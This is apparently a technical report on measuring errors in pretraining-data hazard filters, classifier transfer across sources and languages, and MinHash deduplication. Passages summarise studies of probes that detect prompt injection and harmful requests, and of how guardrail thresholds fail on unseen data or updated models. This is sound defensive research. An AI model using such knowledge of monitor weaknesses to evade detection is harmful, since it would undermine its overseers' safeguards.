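Error rates are easier to estimate among the removed documents than among the kept ones. In the running example, an auditor who labels 1,000 of the 4.39 million removed documents should find about 89 targets. That gives a precision of 8.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7.3% to 10.8%, which is narrow enough for most decisions.

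Most projects stop at this point, or earlier. Chen and colleagues read a sample of the documents their weapons filter had flagged and found that these matched the intended target, but they report no similar check on the documents the filter kept. O'Brien and colleagues read a small number of removed documents and concluded that the false-positive rate was probably high. They did not measure either error rate on the corpus because of the labelling required, and they inferred good recall from the trained models' low scores on hazardous questions.

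Even informal reading can show where a filter's precision is worst. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed mostly scientific papers and web pages from the final training stage, and many of these removals looked correct. But most of its removals from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, looked like mistakes. One was a question about protecting .NET software from reverse engineering. An auditor who samples each source separately would notice this problem quickly, whereas a single sample of all removals would contain few StackExchange pages.

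### Auditing the kept documents

Misses are much harder to find. In the running example, the 395.6 million kept documents contain 8,000 targets, or about one in 49,000, so a person could label documents for weeks without seeing a target.

Finding no misses in a sample of kept documents is weak evidence that the filter made none. If a share m of the kept documents are misses, a random sample of n documents contains none of them with probability (1 − m)^n, which is close to e^(−mn) when m is small. This probability is 5% when mn is about 3. An auditor who finds no misses in n documents can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share of misses is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

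If an auditor checks 3,000 kept documents and finds no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.1%. Across all the kept documents, that rate would mean about 396,000 misses, roughly as many documents as the whole target class contains. A filter that removed nothing would pass the same test about 5% of the time. If the auditor also knows from the removed sample that the filter caught about 390,000 targets, the result shows only that recall is probably above 50%. To show that recall is at least 98%, the auditor would need to find no misses in a sample of nearly 150,000 kept documents. That would be unlikely if recall were exactly 98%, because a sample of that size would contain about three misses on average.

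Webber warns that a small sample with no misses gives a "misleading impression of perfect recall". He adds that people who evaluate their own search have a reason to keep the sample small, because each extra document is another chance to find something they missed. In one of his examples, 1,000 of the 2,000 documents retrieved are relevant, as are 3,000 of the 100,000 that the search did not retrieve, so true recall is 25%. An auditor who samples 100 documents from each group will estimate recall at 31% on average. About one auditor in twenty will find no relevant documents in the unretrieved sample and estimate recall at 100%.

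### Stratifying by score

The usual remedy is to divide the kept documents into groups, called strata, by their filter score and to sample some groups much more heavily than others. If the scores are reasonably accurate, most misses will be just below the threshold. A blocklist doesn't produce a score, but documents can be grouped by whether they contain one listed term or none.

This invented audit of the running example labels 6,000 kept documents. The upper limits are at 95% confidence for each row.

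| Kept documents | Number | Sampled | Misses found | Estimated misses | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2 million | 2,000 | 6 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Middling scores | 20 million | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Low scores | 374 million | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 560,000 |

Each sampled document near the threshold stands for 1,000 documents, and each low-scoring one stands for about 187,000. The auditor must apply these weights before adding up the rows, which gives an estimate of 6,000 misses and a recall of about 98.5%. Without the weights, the auditor would find 6 misses in the 6,000 sampled documents, apply that 0.1% rate to all 395.6 million kept documents, and estimate recall at around 50%.

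The stratified estimate is much better than one from a simple random sample, but the last row is still a serious problem. If the low-scoring documents contained as many misses as their clean sample allows, recall would be about 41%. More labelling near the threshold wouldn't help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from documents that the filter scores as safe. This group could contain the misses that worry developers most, such as dangerous methods described in everyday words, because those would get low scores.

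The practical way to reduce the uncertainty in that row is to have a language model screen 150,000 low-scoring documents and pass anything suspicious to an expert. If the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pages, the expert will have about 150 documents to read. If none of them is a target, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7,500 misses for the group instead of 560,000, and the middling scores become the largest remaining source of uncertainty. That limit assumes that the screening model misses no targets. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to about 9,300. The screening model should also differ from the model that labelled the filter's training data, or it may overlook the same documents.

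*No Safe Dose* (2026) describes a check of this kind on image data. The researchers used a safety filter to build a training set with no unsafe images, but they note that the 0% figure holds only by the filter's own labels. They had three other judges examine the images it kept, and the three unanimously judged only 0.1% of them unsafe. Models trained on such data still produced unsafe images for 13–23% of adversarial prompts, and the researchers concluded that the filter had missed far too few images to account for this.

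### Stating the interval

Estimates of recall need intervals that reflect how lopsided the uncertainty is. The familiar formula, an estimate plus or minus two standard errors, works poorly when a sample contains few or no misses. With none, it gives a margin of zero. Webber compared several alternatives and recommends a Bayesian one, which for two groups works as follows:

1. For the removed documents, compute a probability distribution for the number of targets, given the number found in the sample. Webber uses a beta-binomial distribution with both starting parameters set to 0.5.
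2. Do the same for the kept documents.
3. Draw one number at random from each distribution and compute recall from the pair. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

When the sample is stratified, the auditor draws a number for each stratum and adds the numbers up before computing recall. The beta-binomial is useful when a sample covers a sizeable part of its group. That rarely happens with a pretraining corpus, so the simpler beta distribution usually gives nearly the same answer.

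The published result should include the size of each stratum, the size of the sample drawn from it, and the number of targets found in that sample, so that readers can recompute the interval. Without these numbers, readers can't tell whether a reported recall of 98% is based on a sample of 150,000 kept documents or on no kept documents at all.

### Filters in two stages

Many developers run an inexpensive filter over the whole corpus, then a better one over the documents it flags. The second filter would raise the low precision in the running example. Suppose it reviews the 4.39 million flagged documents, confirms 95% of the targets and wrongly confirms 5% of the rest. It then removes 372,400 target documents and about 200,000 others, so precision rises from 9% to 65%. Missed targets also rise, from 8,000 to 27,600.

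If the two stages err independently, their combined recall is 98% × 95%, or 93%, and their combined false-positive rate is 1% × 5%, or 0.05%. Real filters seldom err independently. For example, both stages may have trouble with a dangerous text that contains few technical terms. When they miss the same documents, combined recall is slightly higher than the product, but it can't exceed the weaker stage's recall, here 95%. Shared false positives have a larger effect, and they lower precision. The harmless documents that reach the classifier are those the blocklist has wrongly flagged, and the classifier will wrongly flag them more often than it would random web pages. A developer should therefore measure the classifier's false-positive rate on documents that the blocklist has flagged.

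The classifier can't catch a document that the blocklist let through, so recall with O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist can't exceed 98% for papers and rewritten papers. The limit for ordinary web text is unknown.

Developers can instead run two filters and remove whatever either one flags. This reduces misses but adds false positives. Chen and colleagues tried it with their classifier and a list of hazardous names. They found no consistent improvement over the classifier alone, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of what the list did.

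O'Brien and colleagues ran their two filter stages in sequence and tried two thresholds for the classifier. The table gives the share of documents that each version of the filter removed. The corpus had about 410 million documents for the main part of pretraining and 89 million for the final part, which contained more scientific text.

| Filter | Main pretraining | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
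| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | – | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier confirmed only about a ninth of the blocklist's flags in the main corpus. The language-model labeller had put almost exactly the same share of flagged web pages in the target class. This agreement is reassuring, but it is not independent evidence because the classifier was trained partly on those labels.

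The threshold of 0.0105 is far more cautious. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, a document at that threshold would have about a 1 in 95 chance of belonging to the target class. The developers would be accepting up to 94 wrong removals to remove one more target document, though they don't present the choice in these terms. In the final stage, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 removed another 2.6 million documents.

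The number of targets that the two-stage filter misses is unknown. O'Brien and colleagues report the blocklist's precision and recall on their test set, but they give no held-out figures for the classifier at either threshold. Those figures are also missing from the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the unfiltered model released with the paper. The omission is surprising because the labels already existed and scoring the classifier against them would have taken very little computation.

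It matters more than usual here because the developers replaced removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of scientific text roughly constant. Any target document that the classifier wrongly approved could therefore enter the training data as a replacement. In the final stage, the classifier approved about 3.9 million flagged documents at the lower threshold. An audit of this filter should sample that group most heavily, since it is small and probably has a higher share of missed target documents than the rest of the kept text.

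## Testing classifiers on sources, formats and languages they were not built from

An audit measures a filter's performance on one corpus, but developers later add sources and languages, and each new crawl contains text on subjects that did not exist when they labelled the classifier's training documents. Those documents also tend to come from a few convenient sources, while the filter has to run on every source in the corpus. To test a classifier on unfamiliar text, a developer can exclude some kinds of text from its training data and measure its performance on them.

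### Why a random split overstates performance

The test set is usually a random share of the labelled documents, so it comes from the same sources as the training set. If all the target documents in the pool are journal papers and all the others are web pages, a classifier could score almost perfectly by learning to recognise the layout of a journal paper. A random split would not reveal this, because the layout predicts the label just as well in the test set.

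Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how well classifiers that detect attacks on AI models, such as requests for harmful help and instructions hidden in emails, work on sources they were not trained on. Fomin pooled 18 collections of prompts, 105,000 prompts in all, and trained linear probes on a Llama model's activations. Ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pool at random into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four, gave an AUC of 0.996. Leaving out one whole collection at a time and testing on it gave an AUC of 0.912. For probes on three other models, the AUC fell by between 8 and 16.5 points.

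Six of the collections came with their own test sets, which allows a comparison for each:

| Collection | Share that are attacks | Accuracy, collection in training data | Accuracy, collection left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

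(The two accuracy columns use different samples of each collection, so small differences mean little.)

Twelve of the 18 collections contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can often label a prompt correctly just by recognizing which collection it came from. A separate classifier identified the right collection for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. But recognizing collections can't fully explain the drop in accuracy on left-out collections, because accuracy also fell by 18 points or more on two collections that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small collections more weight, and the best raised accuracy on left-out collections by only 0.7 points.

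Prompts are much shorter than pretraining documents, so the size of the gap may not carry over to corpus filters, but the cause probably does. In the label set that O'Brien and colleagues built, for example, the texts on physics, economics and law are all non-target, so a classifier can label them correctly by recognising the subject. The general biology papers are a better test because they come from the same database as the target papers.

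### Leaving out a source, a format or a period

The basic design, Fomin's, is to train a classifier on every source but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each source. This takes one training run per source, which is practical for small classifiers. A less demanding version sets some sources aside at the start and trains only once. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test set of this kind, built from sources deliberately excluded from training.

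The left-out source has to differ substantially from the others. Mendu and colleagues drew their training pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, but the last two are cleaned-up versions of Common Crawl, so leaving out one of the three would test very little. Fomin had two closely similar collections of harmful requests. Accuracy on them was 71.1% when one remained in the training data and 44.6% when Fomin left out both. Rathi and Radford trained their medical classifiers on a mixture that was about three-quarters academic text and tested them only on web documents. This is harder than testing on a random split, but the other quarter of the training data came from the same web collection, so it tests a change in the mixture rather than transfer to an unseen source.

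A format test checks whether a classifier recognises the same knowledge in another form. O'Brien and colleagues' label set would suit this well because it includes papers rewritten as exams. A developer could leave all the exams out of training, then test on exams made from papers that don't appear in the training set in any form, so that the classifier hasn't already seen another version of the same paper.

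To test a classifier across time, the developer trains it on documents written before some date and tests it on later ones. The crawl date does not reliably show when a document was written, since a page crawled this year may be ten years old.

Testing on later data and testing on unfamiliar sources can expose different faults. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) examines classifiers that look for security flaws in computer code, using pairs of flawed code and its repaired version. The classifiers labelled both members of a pair correctly 19.8% of the time for code from a later period and 18.9% for code from unfamiliar projects. Random guessing would get 25%. Newer code of every class tended to drift away from the training examples. Code from unfamiliar projects caused a more specific problem. Local naming habits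 and custom macros made repaired code look like the flawed code in the training set, which set off false alarms. A developer who tested only on later code could easily miss this problem.

In all these designs, the developer should choose the threshold on documents from the training sources and then freeze it. Picking the best threshold for each left-out source would require labels from that source, which the developer won't have when the filter runs on text from a new source.

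### Why the ranking can hold while the threshold fails

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in a new source is higher by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change, but more documents cross the threshold.

Suppose a classifier's scores for non-target documents are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for target documents are also normally distributed, with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation. The developer fixes the threshold at 2.33, then applies the filter to two new sources, one where all scores are 1 higher and one where they are 1 lower.

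| | Training sources | Scores 1 higher | Scores 1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 9.2% | 0.04% |
| Recall | 95% | 99.6% | 75% |

In the last column, the filter misses a share of the target class five times as large as before, but the AUC does not reflect the increase.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found the same thing with real probes for harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze it, and then replaced the language model whose activations the probe reads with an updated version. In the worst case the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. Here the model changed and the texts stayed the same, but a change of texts can shift scores in the same way.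 (The result also matters directly to anyone who filters a corpus with a probe and later upgrades the model underneath it.)

A developer should therefore report three numbers for each left-out source, next to the same numbers for the training sources:

- Recall at the frozen threshold. On Fomin's all-attack collections this ranged from 43% to 99%.
- The false-positive rate at the frozen threshold. On Fomin's five harmless collections it ranged from 0.4% for a set of general instructions to 17.4% for company emails. The average of 6.8% describes neither.
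- AUC, or another measure of ranking, which shows whether moving the threshold could help. It requires a source with both target and non-target documents. It should also be separate for each source, because Fomin's overall 0.912 covers mixed collections with AUCs from 0.655 to 0.994.

Precision and F1 are less useful for comparing sources because both change with prevalence.

### The Anthropic study

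Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, chose their classifiers with a labelled test set that turned out to be a poor guide to real pretraining text. Counting variants separately, they built six classifiers for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with a written "constitution" that defines harmful content
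- the same large model with a second constitution, which focused on a different aspect of the subject
- a comparison between an ordinary model and one fine-tuned on harmful documents, which flags a document if the second model predicts its text much better than the first
- the same comparison, except that the second model gets harmful documents as examples in its prompt instead of in training
- a fastText classifier

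They also made a list of hazardous names and scored documents by how densely these names occurred.

No labelled documents were available, so the researchers had language models write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless half by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. A version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests wrote the other half by answering questions from the WMDP benchmark. The prompted classifier had the best F1 on these documents, narrowly ahead of the fine-tuned one. The researchers left out the name list because it covers only part of the target class.

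Chen and colleagues filtered the whole corpus with the fine-tuned classifier, both alone and followed by the prompted classifier, and trained models on the data filtered at several thresholds. The fine-tuned classifier worked on its own, but models trained on data from the two-step filter had slightly more hazardous knowledge than models trained on unfiltered data.

Their explanation is distribution shift, because real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. They add that harm may be hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn the boundary from examples. Distribution shift is plausible, since every test document was a language model's answer to an exam question, while a corpus contains papers, patents, forum threads and badly scanned books. The prompted classifier also ran on the same model that had written the harmless documents, which may have made them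 unusually easy for it to classify.

In one respect, though, the test set should have been an unusually good guide. Its harmful half consisted of answers to WMDP questions, which were also used to test the trained models for hazardous knowledge. So something else may have gone wrong.

The second step may have cleared too much. If both classifiers had to flag a document before the filter removed it, the second step could only restore documents that the first had flagged. A model following the constitution might clear a dry technical paper as legitimate science, although it contains the answers to several WMDP questions. The fault would then lie in the definition, and it could occur even on familiar text. *When Benchmarks Lie* shows how much a prompt's wording can matter. Fomin gave a small Llama model four prompts for spotting instructions hidden in other text, and it caught between 11% and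 93% of them, depending on the prompt. The prompt that caught the most also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection.

The replacement documents could also have contributed. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool to keep it the same size as the unfiltered one, so other documents replaced those they removed. If the filter missed most of the dangerous text, the replacements might have contained about as much of it as the removed documents did.

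The slight increase may be due to chance, and perhaps the original ranking of the classifiers is too. The researchers don't give the size of their test set. If it had 200 documents, half of them harmful, the classifier with an F1 score of 0.96 would have misclassified about four fewer documents than the one with 0.94.

Experts could help to separate these explanations by labelling a few hundred of the real documents that the first classifier flagged and the second cleared. If most were dangerous, the second step would be at fault. If most were harmless, replacement or chance would be more likely. Chen and colleagues read samples of flagged documents, but they don't report reading the ones that the second step cleared.

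### How large the reduction was

For the final filter, Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. They express its effect on multiple-choice tests as a relative score:

score = (accuracy with filtering − chance) / (accuracy without filtering − chance)

A score of 1 means that filtering did not change accuracy, and 0 means that the model does no better than guessing, which gives 25% accuracy. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the score is (30.8 − 25)/(33.7 − 25), or 0.67. The reported reduction is 33%.

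The scores for prose and code are based on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Each score is 2 minus the ratio of perplexity with filtering to perplexity without it. A score of 1 again means no change, but this scale is otherwise unrelated to the earlier one. A score of 0 means that perplexity has doubled, and a model in that state still predicts text far better than guessing would. Of the five tests of harmless abilities, mathematics gave the noisiest results, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others.

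The 33% reduction is less precise than it looks, because both accuracies have an error of ±0.4 points and the 33.7% accuracy is only 8.7 points above chance. The researchers don't define the error. If it is one standard error and the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 22% to 44%. If ±0.4 is already a 95% interval, the range is about 28% to 39%. Either way, the filter almost certainly had some effect, since the 2.9-point drop is at least five standard errors.

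These ranges probably still leave out some of the uncertainty. Even if the researchers used every WMDP question, the choice of questions alone would give each accuracy a standard error of more than 0.7 points, so the ±0.4 must measure something else. Part of that error cancels when the two models are compared, because both answer the same questions. Chen and colleagues also chose the threshold after seeing results at several, which tends to favour one that did well partly by chance. Testing the same threshold on new questions would give a fairer estimate.

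### Transfer across languages

The best evidence on unfamiliar languages comes from quality filters, which select text to keep. The filters in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) use XLM-RoBERTa, a model that turns text in about a hundred languages into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A small network then scores each list. The researchers used exam questions, instructions with answers and similar material as examples of good text, and random web pages as examples of bad text.

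They trained classifiers on different language families, had each one score French web pages, and compared its ranking with that of a classifier trained on French. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order. The French classifier used the standard training set. The extended set adds conversations, synthetic instructions and encyclopedia text to the good examples.

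| Training languages | Standard examples | Extended examples |
|---|---|---|
| Romance, including French | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Romance, without French | – | 0.71 |
| Nordic | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Uralic (Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian) | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Germanic | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Slavic | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Indo-Aryan | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Turki and colleagues report that the ranking agreed less well when they took French out of the Romance group (0.71) than when they trained on Nordic languages (0.88), and suggest that closely related grammar may interfere. However, their comparison of 0.71 with 0.89 changes the examples as well as the languages. With the extended examples in both cases, leaving out French lowers the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.71, so most of the drop seems to come from the change in examples.

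The researchers also trained billion-parameter models on French text selected by the classifiers. Average benchmark accuracy was 39.5% without filtering, 40.9% with the French classifier, 40.6% with the Romance classifier that had seen no French, and 41.5% with the Nordic one. Each figure comes from a single run. When they retrained the French classifier on a different random sample of examples, its result fell by 0.8 points, which is more than the Nordic classifier's lead. These results suggest that a classifier with no French training data did about as well as one trained on French, but they don't show that it did better.

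This test left out a language but not a source, because the good examples came from the same datasets in every language. One dataset has exactly 3,572,365 examples in each of dozens of languages, including Icelandic and Norwegian, which suggests that they are largely translations of the same material. The researchers acknowledge that the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise the datasets' templates and formatting. A stronger test would use good French text from a source that had no counterpart in the training languages.

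*Judging Quality Across Languages* found that its classifiers ranked documents in Arabic, Thai and Chinese about as well as in European languages, although their training data contained none of the three. But the test documents were machine translations of the same 511 English pages. Using translations helps isolate the effect of language, since the content stays the same, but it leaves out whatever is peculiar to, say, the Thai web. The classifiers performed noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the underlying language model had been trained on little text in those languages.

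Both projects kept a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring documents rather than using a frozen threshold, which was sensible because scores from different classifiers are hard to compare. In Turki and colleagues' study, a French page needed a score of 0.045 to reach the top tenth with the French classifier, but only 0.027 with the Nordic one. A fixed percentage works less well for a hazard filter, because it would remove the same share of documents from a recipe site as from a virology journal.

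Good transfer by quality classifiers is only weak evidence that hazard filters will transfer well. A blocklist drawn from English papers will miss most Chinese text on the same subject, except where the text contains formulas or Latin names. A developer who trains on many languages should test a hazard filter in each of the larger ones, using some documents originally written in that language.

### What to do when a transfer test fails

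If recall has fallen on the new source but the AUC has not, the developer can lower the threshold for that source. In the invented example, lowering it from 2.33 to 1.33 for the third source brings recall back to 95% at a false-positive rate of 1%. If too many harmless documents score above the threshold, the developer should raise it instead, as long as recall stays acceptable.

Correcting the false-positive rate requires only non-target text. Shire and Kim reset their thresholds on harmless prompts and brought the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. *SynthSentry* (2026) shows that the number of documents matters for a detector of machine-written text. With thresholds based on 15 documents per subject area, the detector wrongly flagged 21% of encyclopedic, legal and clinical texts instead of the intended 5%. With 100 separate documents per area and a resampling method,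 the rate was between 4.4% and 6.7% in every area, though the test used only 30 documents per area at a time. Correcting recall is harder because the developer must first find target documents in the new source.

If the AUC has fallen too, moving the threshold will only exchange one kind of error for the other. The developer should then label text from the failing source and retrain the classifier with it. Retraining on new labels is also necessary when similar text deserves a different label in the new source. *Available Guardrails* (2026) simulated such a change for a system that answers user requests only when it is confident enough, keeping the requests the same but changing some of the correct answers. Reweighting the old data could not help. Fresh labels restored precision to 91%, but the system then answered only about half as many requests. The developer should keep some of the new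 labels for testing. The next transfer test needs a different source, because this one is no longer unseen once the classifier has trained on it.

Excluding the whole source makes sense if it is small or would take a lot of expert time to label. In the earlier example of a corpus with 400 million documents, the filter already removed about 4 million harmless ones by mistake, so excluding a source of 500,000 would add at most an eighth to that loss. Excluding all Chinese web pages would lose far more, so it would be much better to label a few thousand of them. Exclusion also works only if no copies of the text remain elsewhere in the corpus, so the developer has to search the other sources for them.

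## Measuring missed and mistaken matches in deduplication

Deduplication filters a corpus by comparing pairs of documents, whereas a classifier scores one document at a time. A deduplication program can match two documents that are not duplicates, which usually removes a good document from the corpus, or miss two that are, which leaves an extra copy in.

Whether a match is mistaken depends on what counts as a duplicate. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) counts two newspaper articles as duplicates if they came from the same original story, however heavily an editor cut it, but not if one added later news. For its library scans, *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) counts a match between two versions of a book as an error if one has clear additions. A developer who mainly wants to stop a model from memorising text would probably count the updated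 article and the enlarged edition as duplicates too.

### How MinHash decides

Most large projects use MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing, a procedure with five steps:

1. The program cuts each document into overlapping chunks. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used every run of five words. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, used every run of five characters.
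2. The chunks define a similarity score for any two documents, the Jaccard similarity. It is the number of distinct chunks that the documents share, divided by the number of distinct chunks that appear in either.
3. A hash function turns each chunk into a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. It repeats this with, say, 112 different functions. The 112 smallest numbers are the document's signature.
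4. The program splits each signature into bands, for example 14 bands of 8 numbers. Two documents become candidates if all the numbers in at least one band agree.
5. It links the matched documents into clusters and keeps one document from each.

Two 100-word notices that differ in one word near the middle have 96 five-word chunks each, and the changed word affects five of them. The notices therefore share 91 of the 101 distinct chunks between them, a similarity of 0.90. A second changed word, far from the first, lowers the similarity to 0.81, and a third lowers it to 0.73. With five-character chunks, changing one six-letter word in a 600-character notice leaves a similarity of 0.97, so a threshold of 0.8 is much looser for character chunks than for word chunks.

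The signature works because each distinct chunk in the two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number. The two minimums agree only if that chunk is in both documents, so the chance that they agree equals the Jaccard similarity, s. All r numbers in a band agree with probability s^r. The band fails with probability 1 − s^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. So:

probability of becoming candidates = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

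The table gives this probability for five settings that published projects have used.

| Setting | Similarity 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 bands of 8 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.92 | >0.99 |
| 8 bands of 8 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 16 bands of 4 | 0.64 | 0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| 20 bands of 13 | <0.01 | 0.18 | 0.68 | >0.99 |
| 9 bands of 13 | <0.01 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

Penedo and colleagues chose 14 bands of 8 to find documents that are at least 75% similar. A pair that is exactly 75% similar has a 0.77 chance of becoming a candidate. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) describes a pipeline with 20 bands of 13 and a similarity threshold of 0.8. About a third of the pairs at that threshold never become candidates.

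Published probabilities are worth recomputing. *SomaliWeb v1* (Dahir, 2026) states the formula for 16 bands of 4 but prints 0.984 at a similarity of 0.8 and 0.632 at 0.5, where the formula gives 0.9998 and 0.644. At the threshold of 0.8, the program would miss about one pair in 4,600, rather than the one in 60 implied by the printed figure. The error didn't affect the corpus itself.

### Checking the candidates

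Penedo and colleagues treated every candidate pair as a match, so about 5% of the pairs that are only half similar count as duplicates. Dahir added a check and counted a candidate pair as a match only if its exact Jaccard similarity was at least 0.8. Reflection AI also checks candidates, using edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

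Alrashed and Orabona instead estimated each pair's similarity from the signatures, as the share of the 112 numbers that agree, and required at least 0.8. This takes little computation but adds error. For a pair with true similarity s and k hash functions, the standard error of the estimate is √(s(1 − s)/k), or 0.038 for 112 functions at a similarity of 0.8. A pair whose true similarity is exactly 0.8 fails the check about half the time, and its overall chance of a match falls from 0.92 to about 0.50. At a true similarity of 0.85 the chance is about 0.92, and at 0.75 it is about 0.11. The check reuses the numbers that formed the bands, so the probabilities of passing the banding step and the check can't simply be multiplied. The check does reduce false matches, with the chance of a match at 0.7 dropping from 0.56 to about 0.01. An exact check would remove those false matches without adding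 misses above the threshold.

### Why rare false matches matter

A corpus of 100 million documents forms about 5 × 10^15 pairs. If every pair of unrelated pages had a similarity of 0.01, a program using 14 bands of 8 hashes with no further check would make about 7 false matches in the whole corpus. At a similarity of 0.05 it would make 2.7 million, and at 0.1 about 700 million. Menus and cookie notices that the text extractor failed to remove can therefore cause many false matches by making unrelated pages slightly more similar.

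The rare-target problem from the earlier arithmetic on documents also applies to pairs, and it gets worse as the corpus grows because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of documents. Even in the small test set that Silcock and colleagues built, 14,211 articles form 101 million pairs, of which only 54,996 are duplicates. A program that found every duplicate but wrongly matched 0.1% of the other pairs would make almost two false matches for each true one.

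Clustering can then chain unlike documents together. If A matches C and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B have little in common. Consider a page with a similarity of 0.5 to each of 50 pages in a cluster. With 14 bands of 8, it has a 94% chance of matching at least one of them if the matches are independent. (The chance is lower if the 50 pages closely resemble one another, as they often do.)

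Unusually large clusters are a warning sign of false matches. On 10 million newspaper articles, Silcock and colleagues ran MinHash with 15 bands of 2, a setting at which two articles with a similarity of 0.1 match 14% of the time. The average cluster had 11.6 articles, whereas a reprinted article appears 6.3 times on average in their hand-labelled data. False matches probably inflated the clusters.

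Counting wrong pairs can also exaggerate the damage. One false link between two clusters of 500 documents creates 250,000 wrong pairs, but the corpus loses only one document, because it keeps one representative instead of two. A single false link can never remove more than one document. Many missed pairs are harmless. If the program misses one pair among ten copies of a press release, the other links usually keep all ten in one cluster. Developers should report how many documents they wrongly removed or kept, not only how many pairs they misjudged.

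### Error against the threshold

The easiest errors to measure are departures from the program's own rule, such as pairs that it matched although their Jaccard similarity is below the threshold. Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Zyda*, report these rates for a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens:

| Threshold | Setting | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32 bands of 4 | 5.4% | 3.4% |
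| 80% | 9 bands of 13 | 2.5% | 3.3% |

The rates come from a calculation that uses only the band settings. They match two areas on a graph of the matching probability, the area under the curve below the threshold and the area above the curve beyond it. Such an area equals a share of pairs only if similarities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but nearly all the pairs in a real corpus have similarities close to 0. The program also misses 60% of the pairs that are exactly 80% similar, which the 3.3% figure does not show.

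Tokpanov and colleagues then sampled 4.8 million matched pairs and found that the share below the threshold agreed well with the derived rate. The sample is the better evidence because it consists of matches the program made. But it measures the share of matches that are wrong (one minus precision), which is a different quantity from the derived rate, so their agreement is partly luck. A sample of matched pairs also can't show which duplicates the program missed.

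Comparing the output of two deduplication programs can reveal faults in the software. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which presents an Armenian corpus, compared its own program with a standard one on the same 100,000 documents. The two agreed on 99.2% of the documents, although only 71.9% of the clusters were identical. Clusters that both programs found had a median similarity of 0.79, while those that only one found had a median of 0.62. That is below the intended threshold of 0.72, where chance strongly affects which documents are matched.

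The same project shows why a small sample can't be used to estimate how much duplication a corpus contains. The full run flagged 22.4% of 5.8 million documents. In a 1% sample, a reference program found duplicates among only 0.8%, because a document and its copy seldom both land in the sample. (A 1% sample of documents contains about one in 10,000 of the pairs.)

### Error against human judgement

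A deduplication program can apply its rule correctly and still miss pairs that people would call duplicates or match pairs that they wouldn't. Nobody can search millions of documents by hand for every copy of a text, so Silcock and colleagues used old American newspapers, which printed news agency stories within a day or so of each other. Student assistants only had to compare front pages from the same few days. They started from clusters found by a very permissive search, split or merged these as needed, and then checked every article left over. Cohen's kappa for agreement between two people on 8,512 labelled pairs was 0.91. The resulting NEWS-COPY dataset has 27,210 articles.

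The researchers scored each method with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree about which items belong together, from around 0 for chance to 100 for perfect agreement. MinHash scored 73.7. Computing the exact overlap of every pair scored 75.0, so the hashing shortcut causes few of the errors. Most come from judging similarity by shared chunks. The duplicates in the test set have an average similarity of 0.30 with three-word chunks and 0.23 with five-word chunks, because editors shortened the stories and the scanning software misread words. With 14 bands of 8 hashes, a pair with a similarity of 0.23 would match about once in 9,000 attempts.

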